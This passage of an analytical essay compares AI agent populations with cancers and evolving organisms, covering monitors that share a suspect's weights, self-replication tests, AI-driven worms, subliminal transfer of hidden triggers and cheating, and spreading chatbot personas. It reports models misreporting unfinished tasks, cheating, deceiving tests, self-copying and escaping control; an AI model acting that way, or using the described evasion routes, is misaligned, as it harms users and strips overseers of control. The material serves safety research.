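Cells in a body acquire mutations separately. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one error per ten billion base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) each time a cell copies its genome, after proofreading and repair. A human cell copies about six billion base pairs, so at that upper rate a new mutation appears roughly every second division. Few mutations matter, and a harmful one in a skin cell does not make the same mutation more likely in its neighbour.

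A company's AI agents, by contrast, can all run on the same weights, and if training left a fault in those weights, every agent has it.

Suppose each of 1,000 cells has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a cheater. On average, 10 will cheat. The number will fall between 1 and 20 more than 99 percent of the time, and a group in which half the cells cheat will practically never occur. Now suppose 1,000 agents run on one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that training left a fault that makes the model misaligned. The average number of misaligned agents is again 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are misaligned and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are.

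The cells will almost always have a healthy majority to do the policing. The agents run on the same weights, so either all of them are aligned and need no policing, or all are misaligned and there is no aligned agent to do it. If a training run has a 1 percent chance of leaving such a fault, the chance that every agent is misaligned is 1 percent whether there are a thousand agents or a million. Setting aside 100 instances as monitors does not help, because they run on those weights too. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and nobody knows how likely a given training run is to leave such a fault.

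Animals face a version of the same problem, since every cell is a cheater in a body that grows from a single mutant cell. A species can survive this because most offspring start from healthy cells and go on to breed. If all of a company's agents fail together, much of the loss falls on the people who relied on them.

A shared fault can, however, be easier for enforcers to find and fix. If it shows in all circumstances, a test of any single instance will reveal it, and the developer can replace the model everywhere at once. Testing one cell, by contrast, can't show that the rest of the body is free of cancer.

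Real faults may well lie between these extremes, because an agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on its context, meaning the instructions, documents, earlier messages and other material it is working from. Suppose a model definitely has a fault, but only 1 context in 100 triggers it. If 1,000 agents work on unrelated tasks, about 10 will misbehave, as with the cells. The other 990 have the same fault but are not acting on it, so they can still police the 10. If all 1,000 work from the same document, again either none or all of them will misbehave.

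There are also cases in between, such as 20 teams of 50 agents in which each team shares one context. Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that a context brings out the fault, and k the number of agents that share each context. The average number of misaligned agents is np, whatever k is, but the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, grows in proportion to k:

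variance = n p (1 − p) k

The table gives its square root, the standard deviation, for n = 1,000 and p = 0.01.

| How the agents share contexts | Average number misaligned | Standard deviation | Chance that none is misaligned | Chance that at least one team of 50 is entirely misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has its own (k = 1) | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% | practically none |
| Each team of 50 shares one (k = 50) | 10 | 22.2 | 82% | 18% |
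| All 1,000 share one (k = 1,000) | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

With teams of 50, the population as a whole almost always has an aligned majority, but that majority doesn't help a team whose members only watch each other, so enforcers would have to come from other teams.

Policing can spread a fault from one context to another. A monitor has to read what the suspect agent has read and written, and if the monitor runs on the same weights, the text that made the suspect misbehave may make the monitor misbehave too. A T cell, by contrast, does not pick up the mutation of a cell it inspects.

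Faults that rarely appear are also hard to find by testing. If 1 context in 10,000 triggers a fault, a developer who tries 1,000 contexts has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Agents that handle a million tasks a day would meet the trigger about 100 times a day. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly argues that developers can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can detect rare catastrophic failures.

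Agents built on different models would probably fail more independently. The gain would be smaller if the developers had trained those models on much the same text or copied each other's methods.

### Domestication or natural selection

If AI systems evolved by natural selection, traits that helped agents leave more copies would become common, and a misaligned agent that gained copies by breaking rules would be a cheater in the full biological sense. Rainey thinks current language models do not yet evolve this way. He describes such systems as showing "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating them, so improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce independently.

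The current dispute starts from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will determine which systems spread. For example, one firm may tell its agents not to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have more options and will generally do better. As firms hand over more decisions to stay competitive, Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive and to seek power.

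Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it has in ants, but he doubts that kinship or the other mechanisms behind it would make AIs cooperate with humans. He also argues that having some developers build altruistic AIs is not enough, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. If he is right, an aligned majority of agents may not last.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this prediction, because dog breeding also meets them. Dogs differ, their offspring resemble them, and some leave more offspring than others, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. On this view, a population is domesticated if humans decide which members breed, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. Developers decide which AI models to build, release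 and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with variants of itself. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

They also compare AI with other risky technologies that competitors developed. Airlines and aircraft makers compete partly on safety, under strict regulation, and flying has become much safer, as has nuclear power. They accept that AI differs from these technologies because it has far more uses and because even its designers do not understand its workings well. But they point out that plant breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. The comparison is fair on that point, but an AI agent, unlike a potato, may behave differently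 when it can detect that it is being tested.

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that works out what its developers want to see and hides its selfish aims. They answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to explain it, AI systems would have to gradually become more selfish over many generations without their designers ever noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's mechanism, but a fault left by training can arise without such a history. Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes caused by deceptive AI.

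They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Even if they are right about evolution, a company could train, test and release an agent that turned out to be misaligned, and somebody would still have to police it.

### The argument over evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues set out their own case in *PNAS* in April 2026. They call an AI system evolvable if Darwinian evolution can act on its components, its learning rules or the conditions of its use. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They say that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in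 very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by others that lived off them.

They argue that some AI research is getting closer to an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a program picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because the tests are standard sets of coding problems that humans chose. He published a shorter version of his essay as a commentary in *PNAS* in July.

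His essay also answers their objections to the comparison with domestication. The most serious is that animal breeders select for traits such as fur colour or milk yield, which do not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which decades of selection have made far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. The counterexample is weak because a chess program can only choose moves in a game. Developers build agents to write software and operate computers with little supervision, and an agent trying to escape would use the same skills.

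Selection can make a population of agents less safe even when humans do all the selecting. Cadotte proves that selection can push the population's average rate of unauthorised copying over a safety limit even if no agent's own rate changes. Suppose one variant of an agent makes an unauthorised copy in 1 percent of its tasks and another does so in 5 percent. The second variant works faster, so developers make 1.2 times as many copies of it in each round. If it starts as 1 agent in 100, it will be about half the population after 25 rounds, and the average rate will have risen from about 1 percent to about 3 percent. A developer who measured unauthorised copying could select against it, but one who measured only speed would select for it by accident. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on the first kind of developer, because they assume that the criteria humans enforce are unrelated or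 opposed to those of blind selection.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls reproduction centrally once developers publish a model's weights. Users can easily copy and modify the model, and some will select for versions that evade filters or carry out attacks. Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, as the history of dogs shows, and any harm would come from what the breeders wanted. Whether people direct the selection matters a good deal for the theory of evolution but less for policing agents, since an agent that a criminal has bred to evade filters evades them just as well as one that evolved to do so by natural selection.

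Both sides also say the evidence on deception supports them. Müller and colleagues say that language models already show "deceptive competence", which makes it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry replies that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's chances of having successors, and he cites reports that models have become better aligned over time. But developers can retrain only against the deception they detect. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his argument that a language model has no stake in fooling anyone. That may be true of a single deployed instance, but the prospects of a line of models depend on how its members behave in tests.

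### What each side concedes

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. Like Müller and colleagues, he expects that they would then be very hard to eliminate, because every attempt would favour the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is close to Müller and colleagues' proposal that humans keep control of replication.

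Müller and colleagues concede that the dangerous kind of evolution has not begun. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems exploited security holes to do so, but they write that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They also accept that experts disagree about the size of the threat. Their April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time. They accept this point, but say they meant only that people had known the routes to such a pandemic in advance and could have restricted them. Hendrycks acknowledges that competition has sometimes made technologies safer.

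How near the danger is and how much caution it justifies are still in dispute. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that the principle ignores what people lose by holding back a technology, such as the lives that more nuclear power would have saved from coal pollution. He allows that a narrower rule might make sense for catastrophic and irreversible risks. In a separate *PNAS* letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it.

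Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI that neither side permanently wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He thinks people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones". This would be policing by an aligned majority, and the hunters would have to be free of the fault in the agents they pursue. If a feral agent came from a widely used model, many of the agents sent after it might have the same weights, at least until the feral agent modified its own.

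## Do AI agents go down with the system they harm?

When a cancer kills an animal, the mutations that helped it evade the body's defences normally die too. A species' defences can therefore improve over millions of years, while each cancer has at most one animal's lifetime to get around them.

Bodies lose the advantage of shared fate if cancer cells can move to a new host. Biologists know of only about a dozen lines of cancer that do so in nature. Cervical cancer is not one of them, because the virus that causes it passes between people, but each patient's tumour grows from her own cells.

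### Cancers that outlive their hosts

The oldest known cancer line is the canine transmissible venereal tumour, which dogs pass on mainly by mating. Every case today descends from the tumour of one animal. Geneticists who compared DNA from 546 tumours estimated in 2019 that it lived in Asia between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago, and that the cancer reached the Americas about 500 years ago. The cancer now occurs on every inhabited continent. Its cells carry about 1.9 million mutations, hundreds of times as many as a typical human cancer.

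An immune system normally destroys cells from another animal, as it does a mismatched transplant. T cells attack cells with foreign versions of MHC molecules, which hold protein fragments on the cell surface and differ between individuals. The dog tumour displays few MHC molecules while it grows, and it releases a signal that dampens nearby immune cells. This protection often wears off after some months. The tumour cells then display more MHC molecules, immune cells attack them, and the tumour shrinks or disappears, often after the dog has infected another. The disease rarely kills healthy adults and has not caused dog numbers to fall.

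Tasmanian devils have two contagious cancers, which they spread by biting each other's faces. The first was noticed in north-east Tasmania in 1996. In 2006 Anne-Marie Pearse and Kate Swift reported that tumours from different devils had the same rearranged chromosomes. One devil also had an unusual chromosome in its healthy cells that its tumour lacked, so the tumour could not have grown from that devil's own cells. Researchers found the second cancer in the south-east in 2014. The first cancer began in a female and the second in a male, and later DNA work dated their origins to around 1986 and 2011.

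Cells of the first devil cancer have switched off genes that they need to display MHC molecules, so T cells have nothing to inspect. The genes still work, and an immune signal can turn them back on in the laboratory. Natural killer cells, another type of immune cell, should attack cells that lack MHC molecules, and nobody has fully explained why they rarely stop the tumour. Many cells of the second cancer do display MHC molecules, but mostly versions that many devils share, so a new host's T cells have less to recognise as foreign. Low genetic diversity among devils probably helps both cancers, although devils do reject skin grafts from one another.

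Most Tasmanian devils that catch the first cancer die within about a year. The cancer has spread across most of the island, and in some areas numbers have fallen by more than 80 percent. Researchers estimate that the whole population fell from about 53,000 in 1996 to 17,000 in 2020. The species has survived, partly because many females now breed a year earlier, and a few devils have recovered.

Clams and mussels can catch a leukaemia-like cancer through sea water. Aktipis and colleagues report leukaemia-like disease in 15 species of bivalve, the group that includes clams and mussels, though nobody has shown that it is contagious in all of them. In some populations of soft-shell clams it affects up to 95 percent of the animals in autumn and about 10 percent during the rest of the year. In 2015 Michael Metzger and colleagues compared DNA from soft-shell clams in New York, Maine and Prince Edward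 Island and found that they carried the same line of cancer cells. Researchers have since found other lines in mussels, cockles and carpet-shell clams. One that began in a northern species of mussel has spread to related species in Europe and South America.

Clams and mussels have no T cells or MHC molecules, so they lack the barrier that stops most grafts between mammals. They do have simpler immune defences, and it is largely unknown how the foreign cells get past them. The disease has killed many clams in some beds, but its long-term effect on numbers is less clear than it is for the devils. Something similar has happened to honeybees in South Africa. Since 1990, a single clone of Cape honeybee workers, whose unfertilised eggs develop into females, has spread through colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and caused them to collapse.

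A reader commenting on Boudry's essay on feral AI suggested that a parasite closely tied to one host species tends to become less harmful, since a dead host cannot infect another, and that an AI closely tied to humans would come under the same pressure. Boudry answered that natural selection favours only transmissibility, which fits the contagious cancers better. The dog tumour is mild, but the first devil cancer kills nearly every animal that catches it and persists because a sick devil can infect others for months. Killing the host does little harm to a cancer that has already spread to another. So whether an AI agent goes down with the system it harms depends on what it needs from that system and how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere.

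### What an agent needs to keep running

A tumour damages the body that feeds it, whereas an AI agent often damages one system while running on another. Suppose a small firm rents a coding agent from an AI developer, and the agent wipes the firm's customer records. The firm may go out of business, but the model keeps running in the developer's data centre and serving thousands of other customers.

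The agent still depends on other people. It needs processors, and as another reader pointed out to Boudry, every processor has an owner who wants it for something else. It also needs someone to pay for the computing, and credentials such as passwords and the access keys that let a program use a commercial model. If it loses any of these, the instance stops.

An agent that escaped its developer would need to replace the resources the developer had provided. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes two possibilities that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has considered. The agent might use stolen credentials to run on a commercial service, or it might copy its own weights to hijacked machines and earn money through a freelancing site. It would depend on different people in each case.

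| How the agent runs | Who can stop it | What remains if the system it harms fails |
|---|---|---|
| On its developer's service, for a paying customer | The developer or the customer | The weights, and every instance working for other customers |
| On a commercial service, with stolen credentials | The service, or the owner of the credentials | The weights, which the service keeps, and any other credentials the agent holds |
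| From its own copy of the weights, on hijacked machines | The owner of each machine, for that machine only | The copies on all the other machines |

In all three cases the weights outlast the damage. Ending a deployment stops the running instances but does not delete the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights cannot do anything until somebody runs them, much as frozen tumour cells cannot spread. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall other people's copies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, notes that developers cannot patch weaknesses in such models either, because they no longer host them.

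An agent resembles an ordinary cancer in that what it learns while evading a monitor is lost when the run ends, unless the agent or someone else saves its notes. What it learns does not normally change its weights. A developer whose agents harm customers may lose business or face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to police its agents but does not make an agent's survival depend on the customer's.

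### Tests of self-replication

An agent that could get its own weights, processors and money would shed most of these dependencies. Researchers have used isolated networks or simulated services to test how close models come to doing this.

UK AISI's *RepliBench* (April 2025) divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring the money or computing power to run them, and keeping access while avoiding human control. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (its "pass@10" score) on 15 families, or on 9 if only the hardest versions counted. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach 50 percent with only about a 7 percent chance on each, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. That may be enough for an agent that can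 keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure raises an alarm.

Every model failed the test of financial firms' identity checks, though the institute expected this to change as image generators improved. The institute tested the parts of replication separately. A model that cannot do one of the necessary parts probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Some models also refused tasks or reported finishing tasks they had not started, so the scores may understate what they could do.

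The trends report follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. UK AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 13 percent of the time. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute had not yet found evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously.

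*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) later tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and GPT-5 in none, while the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached 81 and 33 percent. The two newer models were copying the weights of Qwen, which anyone can download, so their scores do not show that they could get their own weights out of their developers' data centres. Two Qwen models also succeeded, and the smaller, with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), reached 33 percent while running on a single data-centre chip. A model whose weights are already public does not need to steal them before copying itself.

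*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar test, in which researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself between machines, into an isolated network. Individual attempts often failed, but copies kept returning to difficult targets until one got in, and the worm did not depend on any single machine. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 92 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

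An Anthropic report of 12 October 2026 describes tests on cheaper hardware. Researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* also describes a test with eight simulated Android devices, in which a model called GLM-5.2 spread an AI worm to all eight in four of five trials. When copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, success rates in one test rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent later. Such notes could let an AI agent keep some of what an ordinary cancer loses when its host dies.

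The headline result is weaker than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was too large for the simulated devices and ran on a separate server. GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. The researchers had left the devices without passwords and tested no real security controls. No model small enough for such devices completed the sequence unaided. Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but it bases this on the past trend in general ability, and a small model that was capable enough would still run very slowly on a television box.

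These tests measure ability, usually after researchers have told the model to replicate. There is a little evidence about what models do without that instruction. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. According to InfoQ (2026), the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, and they did not try to copy themselves out. Some agents can evidently do damage outside their test environment without trying to outlast it, but a handful of incidents is weak evidence of how often others would try.

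### How far the record of computer worms carries over

Boudry thinks the history of computer viruses and worms is a reason not to expect feral AI to take over. Self-spreading programs have circulated since the 1980s, some designed to change their form to avoid detection. Billions of machines have been exposed to them, but they have not overwhelmed the internet, and an industry has grown up to hunt them.

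Computer worms have still done a great deal of harm. The Morris worm, released by a graduate student in 1988, copied itself so fast that many infected machines slowed to a stop. WannaCry and NotPetya caused tens of billions of dollars of damage, according to Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*. The internet survived these worms, as Tasmanian devils have survived their contagious cancers, but a system can survive and still be badly damaged.

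Some of the limits on worms would be tighter for AI agents. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. The weights of a 9-billion-parameter model, even compressed to half a byte each, take up about 4.5 billion bytes, or 12 million times as much. Sending files of that size to a television box would be conspicuous, and internet providers could look for it. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that a 9-billion-parameter model running at the speed of the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control), infected roughly two million such boxes at its peak. Together, two million boxes would supply about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. To train a better version of itself, an agent would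 have to steal far more computing power, and the theft would be hard to hide.

The comparison with computer worms breaks down where they depended on fixed instructions. Many of the most destructive worms exploited known flaws, so owners could stop them by installing a patch. An AI agent that finds one route closed can look for another, and it can work out how to run on a type of device its designers never considered. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called the system in the May test "a worm with a planner attached". He meant this to calm fears, but most earlier worms could not plan.

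Such a worm spreads only if it copies itself faster than people remove it, as Cadotte notes of self-spreading code in general. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's work, says that isolating infected networks cleared 92 percent of Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, in 14 days. At a constant rate, an infected device would last about five and a half days on average. If the 9-billion-parameter model could run on one box and every installation succeeded, each copy would have time to make between 2.6 and 4.8 new ones, and the worm would spread. The larger model needs 15 boxes at once. At the same rate of clearing, it would lose one of them after about nine hours on average, long before it could finish a new installation, which Anthropic estimates takes 71 to 150 hours.

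This calculation is rough, and an agent might keep spare machines or infect better hardware. Still, it suggests that slowness alone would not contain an AI worm, and that much depends on whether a capable model can fit on a single cheap device. A worm could also run ordinary code for routine work and use a model only when something unexpected happened, which would need far less computing power.

Anthropic warns that a worm running on many devices would have no central off switch, and it concludes that society should prepare for a world where such systems "are here to stay". Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Scripps News that this is wrong because people can turn the equipment off. That is true of any one machine, but thousands of owners would each have to find out that a camera or television box was infected. Many of these devices never receive a patch, so a cleaned device may be infected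 again. Schneier also argues that putting the burden on device makers and internet providers lets AI companies escape responsibility for what they build.

The history of computer worms is less informative about an agent that never escapes. A misaligned agent running on its developer's own service already has processors, credentials and a paying customer, and it keeps them for as long as it seems useful. It would not need to hide gigabytes of traffic or find a new host, and its weights would remain after the customer it harmed was gone.

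## What do AI agents inherit, with no germline and no single-cell stage?

In an animal, nearly everything heritable has to pass through the germline and a single fertilised egg, so offspring don't inherit mutations from the rest of the body. AI agents have no such channel. Their behaviour depends on weights, instructions, notes and tools, and each of these can pass to another agent without the others.

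### Routes of inheritance

| Route | What passes | Closest biological parallel | Works between unrelated models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Everything that training fixed | Descent, as in a clone | The copy is the same model |
| Training on another model's output | Skills and habits, including some that the output does not show | Horizontal transfer, or descent if the student is the teacher's next version | Yes, but hidden traits pass weakly if at all |
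| Shared memory files | Notes, plans and mistakes | Horizontal transfer | Yes |
| Prompts and reusable skills | Instructions and code | Horizontal transfer | Yes |
| Successors that an agent writes itself | Any of the above, with the agent's changes | Descent with mutation | Yes, if the successor runs on another model |

An agent that writes its own successor may alter it. Cadotte points out that successors also inherit the limits on copying, so one edit can loosen those limits for every later generation. Forbidding an agent to modify itself does not prevent this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in 2013 that the agent could get around the ban by building an altered successor outside itself.

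Memory files, prompts and skills are mostly text, which any model can read. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated neighbours on small loops of DNA, and an agent can similarly pick up a trick from a shared file, whoever wrote it. Attackers have already used this route. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay, cites ClawHavoc, an attack through skills for the agent framework OpenClaw.

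An agent can get its weights from one source, its skills from another and its notes from a third. It can also pass on what it learned while running, which the germline prevents in animals. If it finds a way past a monitor and writes it into a shared file, agents built on other models can use it the same day.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that the student can learn more than the output shows, contrary to what most developers had assumed. *Nature* published their work in April 2026.

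Researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical request, which gives five numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and asks for up to ten more of at most three digits. The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. They then fine-tuned (trained further) another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, this copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for copies trained on the output of a neutral model.

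Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning and found that it also works for harmful traits. One student whose teacher had been made malicious proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that such answers persisted after the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

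The effect has two limits that matter for policing. It failed when teacher and student came from different base models (the models each started from before fine-tuning), for example when GPT-4.1 taught one of Alibaba's Qwen models. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* reports that it also failed when the researchers showed a model the teacher's output without training the model on it. A monitor that only reads such numbers does not acquire the trait from them, but a model trained on them may.

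Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the shared base, and a simplified version is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the model's outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs changes its weights by

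step = η JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying by Δ shows whether the student is moving the teacher's way:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never goes against Δ, the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the examples are about. If the student has a different base model, its weights are arranged differently, and Δ no longer points towards the trait. The argument covers only one small step and does not show how much of the trait the student will acquire.

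### How robust the effect is

Later experiments gave conflicting results on this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on to them. The add-on's "rank" sets how much it can change. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the test. One Qwen student model, trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its replies when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, and in 13 percent without them. The model without this training mentioned wolves in 9 percent.

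Feng and colleagues then found that the peak at middling ranks came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer fell almost steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student whose weights could all change named the cat 3 percent of the time, while one that could change only through the smallest possible add-on did so 87 percent of the time. They had reason to expect the opposite, because limiting how far a model can change is a standard way to avoid side effects. Both figures come from the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly in that student, so the 87 percent is close to a best case. Full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait, but it needs far more data.

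A test can also miss an inherited trait. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

A love of owls is a simple trait that one line of instruction can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated ones:

- **A hidden trigger.** They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that had seen only the teacher's number sequences did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names.
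- **Cheating.** They made a teacher cheat in a chess game that a player can win only by tampering with it, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, against 10.9 percent for the untrained model.
- **A new skill.** A teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and reached an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect prediction. A student trained on its unrelated text reached 0.38, a little above the 0.27 of a simple linear formula.

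In these experiments, the students learned mostly from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the tokens it output. The skill did not transfer without these probabilities. A hidden trigger did transfer without them, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. A company that distils its own model has the probabilities, but an outsider who collects published text usually doesn't.

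A shared base is less strictly required than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models of 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students showed the trait more strongly than every control student, with a median gain among those of 35 percentage points. When the two started from different random weights and were trained on their text in a different order, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the larger models OLMo and Qwen and found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction.

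Feng and colleagues also describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the preference. The preference can still pass to unrelated models through the remaining answers. Looking more closely, readers and AI judges could often find faint traces of it in those answers.

So far, hidden traits have passed easily between unrelated models only when the text keeps some trace of their meaning, which a careful enforcer might spot. Traits that leave no readable trace have mostly stayed within one family of models. Bacteria have a similar barrier, since they swap stretches of their main chromosome most readily with close relatives, whose DNA matches their own. The barrier helps anyone who polices agents from many developers, but it does little for a company whose successive versions share a base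 model.

### Personas that spread as text

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, describes personas, the characters that a chatbot can adopt, that began to spread among ChatGPT users in 2025. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts on Reddit and other sites. From April, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o reported that they had "awakened" a distinct being. The chatbot's replies, in a mystical style full of spirals, encouraged them to post on the being's behalf.

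Users shared "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat, and "spores", longer files that record one persona so that it can be revived. Some moved their persona to another company's model, often because the chatbot had suggested it. Many posted long manifestos, saying they wanted to get them into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on the later ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a similar persona. This is one observer's reading of public posts, so we cannot tell from it how common the personas were or how much the users contributed.

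*Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied and the persona is only a symptom. If so, a persona can sound kind, and even be kind, while the pattern behind it harms people, and an enforcer who judged by tone would miss the harm. The essay also predicts that harm will depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that spreads through a long relationship needs a user who can still function, while one that spreads through training data needs only a user who uploads a document. The essay predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, and that personas still looking uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

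The *persona self replication experiment*, an informal post from April 2026, tested whether a persona can move into a model's weights.

1. The researchers took a persona's prompt from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favoured the persona without the prompt.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, interviewed this one in character about what a successor should keep and avoid.
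3. Sonnet then played the user in 50 new conversations that followed those answers, and the fine-tuned model supplied the replies.
4. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone.

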